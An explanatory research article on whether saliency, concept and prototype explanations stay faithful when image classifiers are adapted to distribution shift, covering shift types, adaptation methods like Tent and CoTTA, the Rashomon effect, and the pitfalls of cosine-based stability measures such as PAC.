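# Do explanations stay faithful when a model is adapted to distribution shift? Concepts, measures and evidence

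## What do distribution shift, adaptation and a faithful explanation mean?

Machine-learning models are trained on one set of data and then used on another. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and it often lowers accuracy. Engineers can adapt the model by adjusting its parameters, internal statistics or decision rule to the new data, and they usually consider the adaptation complete when accuracy recovers. Many models also come with explanations, such as a heatmap marking the regions of an image thought to have driven the output, but measuring accuracy does not directly test these explanations.

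In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell tumour from normal tissue on lymph-node slides from one hospital, where it reached 99.3% accuracy. On slides from four other hospitals, it averaged 55.8% on the same two-class task. They then replaced the stored statistics in the network's normalisation layers with statistics from the new slides, which required no labels and raised accuracy to 84.0%. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) examined heatmaps for tissue from the same public collection, Camelyon17. After they adapted a network with a method called CoTTA, the highlighted regions on the same image split, moved or spread.

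The two studies used different networks and methods, and in the second, accuracy hardly changed on average, so it was maintained rather than recovered. Together, they suggest that after a hospital buys a new scanner, its model's accuracy might recover while the heatmap highlights different tissue. The pathologist cannot tell from this whether the model has started or stopped relying on misleading features. The heatmap may also never have accurately reflected how the model worked.

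### Corrupted inputs and changed meanings

A model learns from pairs of an input x and its correct label y. Their joint distribution factors into P(x), which describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), which describes how likely each label is for a given input. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, use this to define covariate shift, in which P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Their example is a driving system trained in clear weather that meets fog and snow, which change how cars and pedestrians look but not their correct labels. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) illustrates it with a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.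 Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, cite the redefinition of sepsis, which changed the correct label for some patients by moving the criteria from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction.

Another type is label shift, or prevalence shift, in which the classes look the same but their frequencies change. For example, disease is more common at a clinic that screens a high-risk population than in the training set. The right correction depends on the type of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a correction that works for a new scanner fails when prevalence has changed.

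Researchers disagree on how to classify a change of scanner. Many authors treat image corruption as covariate shift, but Butler and colleagues treat different imaging equipment as a change in P(x | y), the appearance of a given disease. This makes sense because if two monitors give different readings for the same patient, a given reading no longer means the same thing at both sites, so P(y | x) changes too, unlike under covariate shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, avoid the difficulty by naming the cause. They call a change of scanner or protocol an acquisition shift and a change in how people assign the labels an annotation shift.

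Eastwood and colleagues draw a distinction that is useful for judging explanations after adaptation. They picture an underlying scene, such as a piece of tissue, which a measuring device turns into an image. In a measurement shift only the device changes, so the model only needs to recover the features it used before. Other shifts need new features. In one standard benchmark, for example, the "desk chair" class covers quite different-looking objects in the two halves of the data, so the old cues no longer work. The source model may also have relied on a shortcut, a cue that happened to go with the class in training and is missing when the model is used. If a scanner has blurred the image, the explanation of the sharp image is a sensible target for the adapted model. The old explanation is a poor target if the class has changed its meaning, because the old reasons no longer apply, or if the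 model relied on a shortcut, which was a poor reason even before the shift.

Large models can still be affected by the milder kind of shift. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) plotted the internal representations of several large pretrained pathology models. In all but one, the slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen.

### How a model is adapted

The lightest form of adaptation changes no learned weights. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean μ from each channel of features, divide by a standard deviation σ, and then apply a learned scale γ and offset β. The network stores μ and σ from training. If every image from a new scanner is darker, those stored values no longer centre the features, and every later layer receives numbers outside its usual range. Recomputing μ and σ on unlabelled test images corrects this. *Improving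 robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) tested this method on 25 architectures, where it often lowered a standard corruption-error score by around ten points.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning signal that needs no labels. It is the entropy of the model's own prediction:

H(ŷ) = −Σ p(ŷ_c) log p(ŷ_c)

Here p(ŷ_c) is the probability that the model assigns to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, a 50–50 prediction has entropy 0.69, a 90–10 prediction 0.33, and a certain one 0. For each incoming batch, Tent recomputes μ and σ, makes its predictions, and then adjusts γ and β slightly to lower the entropy. The new γ and β take effect from the next batch. These two sets of values make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and all images in a batch share them, so Tent cannot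 make each prediction certain separately.

The evidence for doing this is Wang and colleagues' finding that confident predictions on corrupted images were more often right. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) measured the gain from adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. At the highest strength, accuracy was 56.5% without adaptation, 79.6% with new normalisation statistics and 81.4% with Tent, so most of the gain came from the new statistics. Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones in which the source model was already doing well.

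But minimizing entropy can make a model more confident in wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. On a 100-class version of the corruption test, Eastwood and colleagues found that Tent raised accuracy from 36.4% to 66.0% but also increased calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right, from 19.4 to 25.7 points. Tent's objective does not refer to the features behind a prediction, so there is no reason to expect it to preserve them.

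Other adaptation methods keep the feature-extracting layers unchanged and alter only the last step, the classifier head or decision rule. T3A, for instance, compares each input with class templates that it updates from unlabelled test features. Bahumanya and colleagues point out that a heatmap computed from the unchanged layers can then stay the same while the prediction changes. CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, can be adapted in more ways. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what changes at test time: parameters, an external store such as a cache of earlier test images, or only the way the model combines evidence about the current image. No approach in the paper's comparison was best on every shift.

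Continual methods keep updating the model as conditions change, for example from rain to night, without any signal of when each change occurs. Maharana and colleagues warn that the model may lose what it learned in training and that, because it learns from its own predictions, its errors may compound. CoTTA tries to limit both problems. It draws its training targets from a slowly moving average of past models and from several altered views of each image, and at every step it resets a random selection of parameters to their source values.

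All the methods so far are test-time adaptation (TTA), which uses only unlabelled test data. Fine-tuning is more extensive, because it trains the model further on labelled examples from the new setting and may change every weight. The labels can also reveal a pure concept shift, which TTA cannot detect from unlabelled data alone. In such a shift P(x) is unchanged, so the unlabelled inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, and detecting the shift requires labels or some other outside information.

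### Four kinds of explanation

Attribution maps, or saliency maps, give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. Grad-CAM weights the activations in one layer by the gradients of the class score, which measure how strongly the score responds to each activation. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often a blank one, to the real image.

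Concept scores come from a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first rates named concepts such as "stripes" or "fin" and then predicts from those ratings alone. In the version that Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, a large pretrained model turns the image into a feature vector φ(x), a matrix C of concept directions turns that into scores Cφ(x), and the output is WCφ(x) + b. A reader can therefore multiply each score by its weight in W and see what it added to each class. (Their term "concept-level shift" means a change in the concepts present, such as land behind a bird instead of water. It is not the concept shift defined above.)

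A prototype model classifies an input by comparing regions of it with examples, or parts of examples, that the model learned in training. It then adds up the similarities with a weight for each class. In the models that Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) adapt in *ProtoTTA*, the explanation consists of the similarity scores, the class weights and the location of each match in the image.

Sparse dictionary features are extracted from a network that was not designed to be interpretable. A second, smaller network learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each internal activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers name a direction after it has been learned, by looking at the inputs that activate it most, whereas most concept bottlenecks start with named concepts.

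Concept and prototype scores have an advantage over other explanations because the model computes its output from them. But their labels can still be wrong, since a score labelled "fin" may respond to blue water. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

### Faithful, stable, plausible, correct

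Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible when it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong. Stability is how little an explanation changes between two stated conditions, such as two scans or two versions of a model, and correctness refers only to the prediction.

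Correct prediction, faithfulness, stability and plausibility can each occur without the other three. Suppose a tissue classifier is given two scans of the same sample. If it labels both correctly but its explanation method highlights random marks that differ between the scans, only the prediction is good. If it calls healthy tissue a tumour because of an ink spot on one scan and a scratch on the other, a heatmap that highlights the ink and then the scratch is faithful, but it is unstable, the label is wrong, and no pathologist would accept the reasons. If the label is wrong and the method highlights the top left corner of every image, whatever the model computes, the explanation is stable but neither faithful nor plausible. Finally, a separate network trained to imitate the outlines pathologists draw could produce explanations that are plausible but neither stable nor faithful. It might trace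 a convincing contour around a gland on one scan and around a cluster of cells on the other, when the classifier relied on stain colour and got the answer wrong.

A persuasive but unfaithful explanation is dangerous in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They also show why usefulness is no substitute for faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the system's decision. For the same reason, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or explanations that people have labelled "right".

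They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a single counterexample is weak evidence about how far one can rely on the method.

Researchers often criticize an explanation method as unstable if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They assume that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. That may be fair when the model stays fixed, but adaptation changes the model, and if its reasoning has changed, a faithful explanation has to change too.

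### Four cells and two comparisons

Any study of explanations under adaptation involves two models and two versions of the input, which gives four explanations to compare.

| | Clean input | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|
| **Source model** | A | B |
| **Adapted model** | D | C |

The clean reference measures restoration by comparing the adapted model's explanation of the shifted input (C) with the source model's explanation of the clean input (A). Abootorabi and colleagues make this comparison for prototype activations, using cosine similarity. Eastwood and colleagues make it for internal features, on handwritten characters with synthetic distortions. Two of the methods they tested reached similar accuracy, 70.3% and 67.9%, but the features' average distance from their clean values was 2.9 for the first and 2.0 for the second, compared with 3.2 for the unadapted model. The first method therefore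 achieved most of its accuracy without restoring the original features.

Bahumanya and colleagues use the source-model reference, which compares the explanation of a shifted image after adaptation (C) with the explanation of the same image before adaptation (B). Using the same image isolates the effect of adaptation, but the shift may already have degraded B, which serves as the standard.

An explanation C cannot always be close to both A and B. For any ordinary measure of distance d, d(A, B) can be no larger than d(A, C) + d(C, B), so if the shift has moved the explanation a long way, C must be far from at least one of them. In that case, an adaptation that restored the clean explanation perfectly would make d(A, C) zero and d(C, B) equal to d(A, B), and a study that compared C only with the source-model reference, B, would record it as highly unstable. The distance d(A, B), which measures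 the effect of the shift before adaptation, should therefore accompany either distance. Comparing D with A shows whether adaptation has altered the explanations of the data that the model originally handled well.

The choice of reference also depends on practical limits. A hospital can keep a frozen copy of its source model and run the source-model reference on every new slide. The clean reference needs a clean version of the same input, which is easy to get when researchers add the corruption themselves but rarely available otherwise. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) came close with real equipment in *SCORPION*, where they digitised 48 slides on five scanners and cut out 480 matching regions. When they pooled simple colour statistics from all the images, the scanners overlapped heavily. When they subtracted from each image its counterpart from one reference scanner, most of the scanners separated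 clearly, because variation between tissues had been hiding the variation between machines. Comparing explanations requires the same pairing of inputs. Even here, "clean" only means the scanner chosen as the reference, and a concept shift such as the new definition of sepsis has no clean version at all.

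## How can a model stay accurate while its reasons change?

A model can recover its accuracy after adaptation without recovering its reasons, meaning the features that drive its output and how far each one counts for or against a class. Most data contain several cues that predict the same label, so the adapted model may rely on different cues than before. Even two models that always give the same output can divide the calculation into concepts differently. Explanations therefore need to be compared before and after adaptation, even when accuracy recovers.

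### Redundant cues

Suppose that every tumour slide in a training set has enlarged nuclei and a purple tint, and that no healthy slide has either. Let n stand for the nuclei and t for the tint, each +1 when present and −1 when absent, and let the model's score for "tumour" be

an + (1 − a)t

where a is a number between 0 and 1. In the training data n and t are always equal, so the score is +1 for every tumour and −1 for every healthy slide, whatever the value of a. All these models have the same accuracy and the same confidence. But at a = 0.9 the nuclei supply nine-tenths of the score, and at a = 0.1 the tint does. The difference affects predictions only when the cues conflict, for instance on slides from a scanner that turns healthy tissue purple. As long as the cues still coincide in the new data, adaptation could move a from 0.9 to 0.1 and accuracy would not register it.

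Breiman (2001) called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gives three such equations as an example. Together they use 14 different variables, and only one appears in more than one equation. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

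D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 100 language models to rate the similarity of two sentences, varying only the random seeds. Each model's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. Across models, the correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Test performance was only weakly related to how much a model relied on gender.

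Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, cautions that the Rashomon effect may be weaker when the input determines the label. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two people with identical records may have different medical outcomes. This matters here because many adaptation experiments use images. But D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that as image models grew larger and more accurate, researchers found more ways to do well on a test set than they had expected. The 2020 experiments support this. Image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on clean photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Heavy blur or fog can also leave an image compatible with several labels, which makes the problem noisy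 in Rudin's sense under the same conditions that call for adaptation.

Differences in accuracy are indirect evidence about a model's reasons. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) instead compared attribution maps. They trained pools of 100 networks and compared those with similar accuracy, using only inputs that both networks assigned to the same class. Pairs that differed in their starting weights generally shared fewer of their most important features than pairs that differed in the order of their training data, although the gap was small on images. They do not treat low overlap as conclusive evidence of different mechanisms, and they note that attribution methods can disagree even about a single network.

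Concept bottleneck models are easier to compare directly because they show how much each concept adds to the output. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten at a time with an objective that rewarded differences in how they scored concepts. They counted a model as equally good if its accuracy was within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's. One model recognized beavers largely by the absence of traits such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another relied on chewing teeth and small size, and a third mainly on the absence of hands. All the concept ratings behind these examples were correct. For the animal photographs, the models' top-ten lists included 59 different concepts in total, compared with the ten that full agreement would have given. Ordinary retraining from different seeds,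 with no reward for variety, still gave 43.

### The same output from different concepts

Redundant cues produce models that differ on some possible input. In a linear concept model, the reasons can differ even when the outputs never do. The model that Choi and colleagues adapt computes WCφ(x) + b, with concept directions C and class weights W. Take any invertible matrix A with one row and one column per concept, and replace C with AC and W with WA⁻¹. The output is then

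(WA⁻¹)(AC)φ(x) + b = WCφ(x) + b

because A⁻¹ undoes A. This holds for every class and every input, clean or shifted.

For example, suppose a model scores an image 3 for "fin" and 1 for "stripes", with weights of 2 and 1 for the class "tiger shark". Ignoring b, the logit (the raw class score before conversion to a probability) is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Now let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the stripes score to the fin score and leaves the stripes score unchanged.

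| | Original model | Transformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (fin, stripes) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Weights (fin, stripes) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Contribution of "fin" | +6 | +8 |
| Contribution of "stripes" | +1 | −1 |
| Logit | 7 | 7 |

Stripes change from evidence for a tiger shark in the original model to evidence against one in the transformed model. The score labelled "fin" now includes the stripes, so its weight of 2 counts them twice, and the weight of −1 on "stripes" subtracts them once. The cosine similarity of the two score vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is 13/√170, or about 0.997. Comparing only the scores would therefore show almost no change, because the reversal is in the weights.

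Choi and colleagues fix the length of every concept direction at 1, but this does not remove the ambiguity. Shortening the combined direction to length 1 and enlarging its weight by the same factor leaves the contributions at +8 and −1. If the original directions are perpendicular, this also raises the cosine between the score vectors to 0.9998.

Whether the model's reasons have changed depends on what counts as a reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's behaviour. The two models behave identically, so on that definition the reasons stayed the same and only the explanation changed. Jacovi and Goldberg refer instead to the model's reasoning process, which did change, because the two models compute different sums. Each explanation correctly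 describes its own model's sum.

The difference matters when people edit concept scores, and being able to do so is one of the attractions of a concept bottleneck. If a user decides that the stripes are only an effect of the lighting and sets their score to 0, the original logit falls from 7 to 6, but the transformed one rises to 8. If the user instead removes the stripes from the photograph, and the original scores change from (3, 1) to (3, 0), the transformed scores are also (3, 0) and both logits are 6. The transformed model therefore responds correctly to a change in the image but wrongly to a correction of its concept scores, because the score labelled "fin" now measures something else.

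An adaptation method that uses only the output cannot detect any of this. The entropy that Tent minimizes, accuracy, calibration error and prediction agreement all depend on the predicted probabilities, which are the same for every A. Adaptation may not drift in this direction, since it starts from the source weights and may stay close to them, but the objective does not prevent it. Freezing the concept directions would prevent this particular kind of drift. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) describes a similar ambiguity one step earlier in the calculation, where transforming the feature space and making a matching change to the concept directions leaves every concept score unchanged.

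Models that learn their concepts with a neural network have even more ways to stay accurate while their reasons change. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The model can code each digit as 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second code from the first, without learning the digits or addition. It gets every training pair right, but for the missing combination, even–odd, it outputs −1, which is not a valid answer. The paper proves that under certain conditions a model must learn the intended concepts and rule, but in its experiments the usual remedies often failed to meet those conditions.

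Concept labels narrow the choice but don't always settle it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that a model trained with them can score concepts accurately and still miss the correct rule. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds that a score may predict its concept well and also contain other information, as the combined fin-and-stripes score would if fins varied much more than stripes. Test-time adaptation has no new labels of either kind.

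### When an explanation should change

Suppose adaptation moves the tumour model from a = 0.9 to a = 0.1, so that it now relies on the tint. If the heatmap moves from the nuclei to the tinted tissue around them, it correctly shows that the model's reasons have changed. A study that compared the two heatmaps would record low stability, although both are faithful.

The heatmap might also move while a stays at 0.9. The explanation has then changed even though the reasons haven't, perhaps because the explanation method samples at random or responds to irrelevant details of the image. Concept scores can also change when the reasons haven't. If adaptation multiplies the stripes score by ten and divides the weight on that score by ten, each concept contributes exactly what it did before, but the score vector goes from (3, 1) to (3, 10) and the cosine drops to 0.58.

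The most dangerous possibility is that a falls to 0.1 but the heatmap stays on the nuclei, because comparing the heatmaps would then suggest perfect stability even though the model's reasons had changed. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) describes this risk with a cancer detector that relies on scanning artefacts while its explanation highlights plausible tissue, so that clinicians trust the prediction for the wrong reasons. Unchanged maps don't guarantee good predictions either, as Bahumanya and colleagues found with some adaptation methods. Sometimes the explanation is just too coarse to show the change. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of, so if the tint is strongest inside the nuclei, a model that switches from shape to colour may produce the same map before and after.

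Stability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. If the model came to rely on the tint instead of the nuclei, a faithful heatmap would change to highlight the tint, and a heatmap that still highlighted the nuclei would be unfaithful. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that even with a single model, explanations of neighbouring inputs may differ simply because the decision boundary varies from place to place. We can infer from a changed explanation that the model's reasons have changed only with separate evidence that the explanations were faithful both before and after adaptation.

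Some tests of faithfulness, however, assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. The assumption is more reasonable if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, since the tumour models with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1 disagree when the cues conflict. But researchers can only check a finite test set, and these two models would agree on all the training slides. A method that gave them the same explanation would pass the test and be wrong about at least one of them. The transformed concept model is a harder case because its outputs match the original model's on every input, yet its sums differ. Researchers have also deliberately trained models so that their explanations change with little loss of accuracy, which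 raises a security concern.

### Should the reasons stay fixed?

Suppose an auditor approved the tumour model at a = 0.9 because it relied on nuclei. If adaptation moves a to 0.1, the audit's accuracy figure may still be correct, but the main reason for approval no longer holds. Other properties may also change. Feng and colleagues trained ten models of comparable accuracy on photographs of faces and measured how much the rate of correctly recognizing an attribute differed between groups for each model. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points, so an auditor who had checked one of the ten would have learned little about the fairness of the others.

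Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that this is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a change alters the risk profile of a high-risk system. They add that explaining only the updated model cannot reveal which of its reasons are new, and that comparing two explanations does not establish why they differ.

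Lending law sets a different requirement. Shanklin and colleagues explain that a US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. If the source model would have rejected someone for a short credit history but the adapted model rejects them for high debt, the lender must give high debt as the reason. The rule requires the stated reasons to be true of the decision, but it does not follow that the model's reasons must stay the same from year to year.

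It can also be desirable for the reasons to change. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate model for the training data had to use it. But a model adapted for a clinic that wants a diagnosis before any doctor has marked the skin should not rely on ink, because there will be none. Choi and colleagues describe two other ways old reasons can fail. The weights that connect concepts to classes may stop working when the mix of concepts changes, as in the Waterbirds benchmark, where land replaces water behind the birds. The original list of concepts may also lack one that the new data require, so the adapted model needs a reason that was unavailable to the source model.

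Knowing the type of shift resolves much of this disagreement, because the approved reasons are still good after a change of scanner but may not be after the disease is redefined. The choice is harder when redundant cues let the old and new reasons predict equally well on all the available data. A model that switches from nuclei to tint in that case gains no accuracy and loses the auditor's assurance, which is a good argument for keeping the approved reasons unless there is evidence against them.

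However, the reasons the auditor approved may themselves have been due to chance, if training with a different random seed would have produced a model with different reasons. Averaging several models is a common response, but D'Amour doubts that it solves the problem, because averaging contradictory causal accounts that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right one. D'Amour recommends stating the requirement explicitly and testing for it. For the tumour model, the auditor could keep a set of slides with altered tint and intact nuclei, and require the model's predictions on them to stay correct after every adaptation.

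## How are internal activations compared with those on clean inputs?

If a model computes its output from prototypes or named concepts, an auditor who wants to measure whether it has kept its approved reasons can compare its activation vector for a shifted input with the vector for the clean version of the same input. Abootorabi and colleagues proposed three measures when they introduced ProtoTTA, a test-time adaptation method for prototype models: prototype activation consistency (PAC), weighted prototype alignment (PCA-W) and prediction stability. All three are simple to compute but easy to misread, mainly because two unrelated explanations can also get a high score.

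### Three measures for prototype models

Let aᵢ be the source model's list of prototype activations for clean input i, and cᵢ the adapted model's list for the shifted version. PAC is the average cosine similarity between them over N inputs:

PAC = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ · cᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives a number that depends only on the angle between them.

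PCA-W measures how much of the strongest evidence comes from prototypes of the correct class. (The name has nothing to do with principal component analysis.) For an input with true class yᵢ, let Tᵢ be the k most active prototypes. Each contributes its activation times the absolute value of its weight for the true class, uᵢₚ = cᵢₚ |W(yᵢ, p)|. PCA-W is the share of the total that comes from prototypes belonging to that class:

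PCA-W = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σ uᵢₚ over p in Tᵢ with class(p) = yᵢ ] / [ Σ uᵢₚ over all p in Tᵢ ]

Prediction stability is prediction agreement with the clean predictions:

Stability = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(adapted model, shifted input) = ŷᵢ(source model, clean input)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two predicted classes match and 0 otherwise. The measures use the following information, described in terms of the four cells defined earlier.

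| Measure | Cells used | True labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | C against A | No |
| PCA-W | C only | Yes |
| Prediction stability | C against A | No |

PAC and stability probably both use the source model on clean input (A) as their reference, but the paper's wording leaves some doubt. It describes PAC as comparing clean and adapted "inputs" and stability as comparing clean and adapted "models". The reference can't be the source model on the same shifted input (B), because the unadapted model would then score 100 on both measures. On corrupted bird photographs, it has a PAC of 88.2 out of 100 and a stability of 54.1%. These results don't rule out the adapted model on clean input (D), since D and A are identical when nothing has been adapted. But one of the paper's figures treats A, the normal model on clean data, as the gold standard.

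PCA-W is computed without clean inputs, so it cannot show that a model's original reasons have returned. A prototype's class also does not reveal what the prototype matched in the image, so PCA-W does not confirm that the model is right for the right reasons, although Abootorabi and colleagues take it to. They describe unadapted models in which prototypes of the correct class respond strongly to background noise, and that response would count as good evidence under PCA-W. The measure also tends to rise with accuracy, because a model usually predicts the class whose prototypes are most active. Finally, it requires every prototype to belong to a class, which makes it hard to apply to the text model in the same paper, whose 50 prototypes are shared between classes.

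### A worked example

Suppose a model has four prototypes, of which the first two belong to the true class and the other two to a rival class. Their activations are (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2) for the clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6) for the shifted image after adaptation. If each prototype simply adds its activation to the score of its own class, the true class led by 1.7 to 0.5 on the clean image and now trails by 0.9 to 1.3. Both the answer and the main evidence for it have changed. The cosine is

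(0.45 + 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.12) / (√1.58 × √1.26) = 0.78

which might pass for reasonably good preservation. Other measures give a very different impression.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.78 |
| Pearson correlation of the activations | −0.81 |
| Spearman correlation of their ranks | −0.60 |
| Overlap between the two most active prototypes | 0 |
| PCA-W with equal weights and k = 2 | falls from 1 to 0 |

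PCA-W detects the reversal here, but how far it falls depends on k. With k = 4, the set includes every prototype, and PCA-W falls only from 0.77 to 0.41.

### Why unrelated vectors can have a high cosine

Vectors whose entries are all positive point into the same corner of the space, so the angle between them can never exceed 90 degrees and is usually much smaller. Suppose the entries of two vectors are independent, with mean m and standard deviation s. The product of two matching entries then averages m², and the square of a single entry averages m² + s². With many entries, the cosine is therefore about

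m² / (m² + s²)

For m = 0.5 and s = 0.15 this is 0.25/0.2725, or 0.92, even though the vectors are unrelated. If the two vectors have the same mean m and spread s and their entries have correlation r, the cosine is (m² + rs²)/(m² + s²). With the values above, the cosine is 0.83 when r = −1, 0.92 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1, so all possible correlations fall in the top sixth of the 0-to-1 scale. In the four-prototype example, where the two vectors differ in spread, uncorrelated activations would have scored 0.86, so the observed 0.78 is worse than chance.

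Real systems show the same effect. *The False Resonance* (2026) examined a model that turns recorded speech into vectors meant to capture emotion. For 1,000 random pairs of recordings from each of six datasets, the cosine was consistently between 0.92 and 0.98. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found a smaller but still considerable effect when it grouped a network's internal activations into clusters. The average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36 in a language model and 0.30 in a vision model. The paper points out that this inflates reported stability, because any method that keeps its vectors near the overall average will appear consistent even if it has learned nothing useful.

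Rescaling similarities can change the chance level of PAC. For its training objective, ProtoTTA converts cosine similarities from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, so a similarity of 0 becomes 0.5. PAC can be computed on either scale. Suppose two prototypes have raw similarities of (0.2, −0.2) on the clean image and (−0.2, 0.2) on the shifted one. The cosine between these two vectors is −1. After conversion, the vectors become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and their cosine is 0.92. PAC values from models with different similarity scales are therefore not comparable.

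Researchers can estimate a model's chance-level PAC by shuffling the pairs, so that each clean vector is matched with the adapted vector for a different image, and computing PAC again. If the real PAC is 0.95 and the shuffled value is 0.92, the adapted model has covered 0.03 of the 0.08 between the shuffled value and 1, or 38%. Shuffling only within each class is a stricter test, because it shows whether the match is specific to the image or would hold for any image of the same class. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recommends reporting a random-pair baseline before any trend in cosine, since a measure that starts at 0.9 for unrelated texts can rise very little for texts that share a meaning. Abootorabi and colleagues report PAC without such a baseline, which makes it hard to judge results like the one on corrupted prostate slides, where the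 unadapted model had the highest PAC of all the methods (88.8) and the lowest accuracy (31.6%).

PAC is also an average over images, so a value of 0.95 could mean that every image scored 0.95, or that nine in ten were unchanged and the tenth fell to 0.5. The second case may matter more to a hospital, particularly if all the changed images show the same disease.

### Scale and output weights

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. If noise shrinks all four clean activations to a tenth of their value (0.09, 0.08, 0.03, 0.02), their cosine with the original is still exactly 1. But the gap between the two class scores falls from 1.2 to 0.12, so the model is much less confident, and a bias term in the output layer could change the answer. Reporting the ratio of the two lengths alongside the cosine would reveal the shrinkage.

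Cosine also treats every prototype or concept as equally important, whatever its weight in the output. It can fall because a concept with zero weight changed a lot, which doesn't affect the decision, and it can barely move when a small change in a heavily weighted concept reverses the decision. Rescaling a concept can also change the cosine. In the earlier concept model, multiplying the stripes score by ten and dividing its weight by ten lowered the cosine to 0.58 without changing any prediction. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes the same effect, which earlier researchers found in matrix factorization models, often used in recommendation systems.

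One remedy is to compare contributions instead of activations. A contribution is an activation multiplied by its weight for a chosen class, with the sign kept, and the measure is the cosine between the two lists of contributions. This solves the problem for the rescaled stripes score, because the contributions are (6, 1) both times and their cosine is 1.

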